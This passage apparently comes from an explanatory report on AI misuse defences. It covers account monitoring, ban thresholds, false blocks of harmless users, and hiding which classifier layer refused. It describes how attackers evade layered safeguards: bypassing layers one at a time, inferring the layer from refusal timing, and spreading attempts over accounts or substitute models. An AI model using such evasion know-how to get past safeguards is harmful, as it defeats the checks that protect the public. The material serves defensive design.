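The operator would review about 170 of every million ordinary accounts. An attacker who tries one variant after another could reach five blocks within minutes. But a biologist whose harmless requests are blocked 5% of the time would get about 50 blocks in 1,000 exchanges, so the number of blocks alone can't justify a ban. A person or a more capable model has to look at what the blocked requests had in common.

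Most of the evidence that monitoring works comes from individual cases. Monitoring uncovered the state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude, though only after Claude had done some of their work. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 used accounts that were exempt from bans, and ordinary accounts might have been banned before the attack succeeded. Neither case shows what share of attackers a monitor catches.

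Attackers can spread their requests over many accounts or test attacks on a substitute model, so developers see fewer blocked attempts from each account. To counter this, developers can link accounts that share payment details or send similar text. This makes evasion harder, but it requires analysing more data about people who have done nothing wrong.

### Refusals that don't reveal the layer

An attacker who knows which layer blocked an attempt can try to bypass the layers one at a time. In the earlier example with three layers, this reduced the average number of attempts from a million to about 300. Developers can counter this by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt.

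The main evidence for this measure is that arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues prepared an attack without access to the target, and it still succeeded on a third of the ClearHarm questions, so hiding the layer would not have stopped them completely.

Making refusals look the same takes more than giving them the same wording. If an input classifier refuses after 0.2 seconds and an output classifier after six, an attacker can tell from the delay which one acted. To hide the difference, the operator would have to delay the early refusals by several seconds, which annoys users whose harmless requests were refused by mistake.

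Anthropic has chosen to be more open and uses notices and refusal codes to tell users and developers when a classifier has acted. This helps customers handle and report false alarms, but it also helps an attacker work out which layer to attack next. An operator could compromise by giving everyone the same plain refusal notice and telling only verified customers which layer acted.
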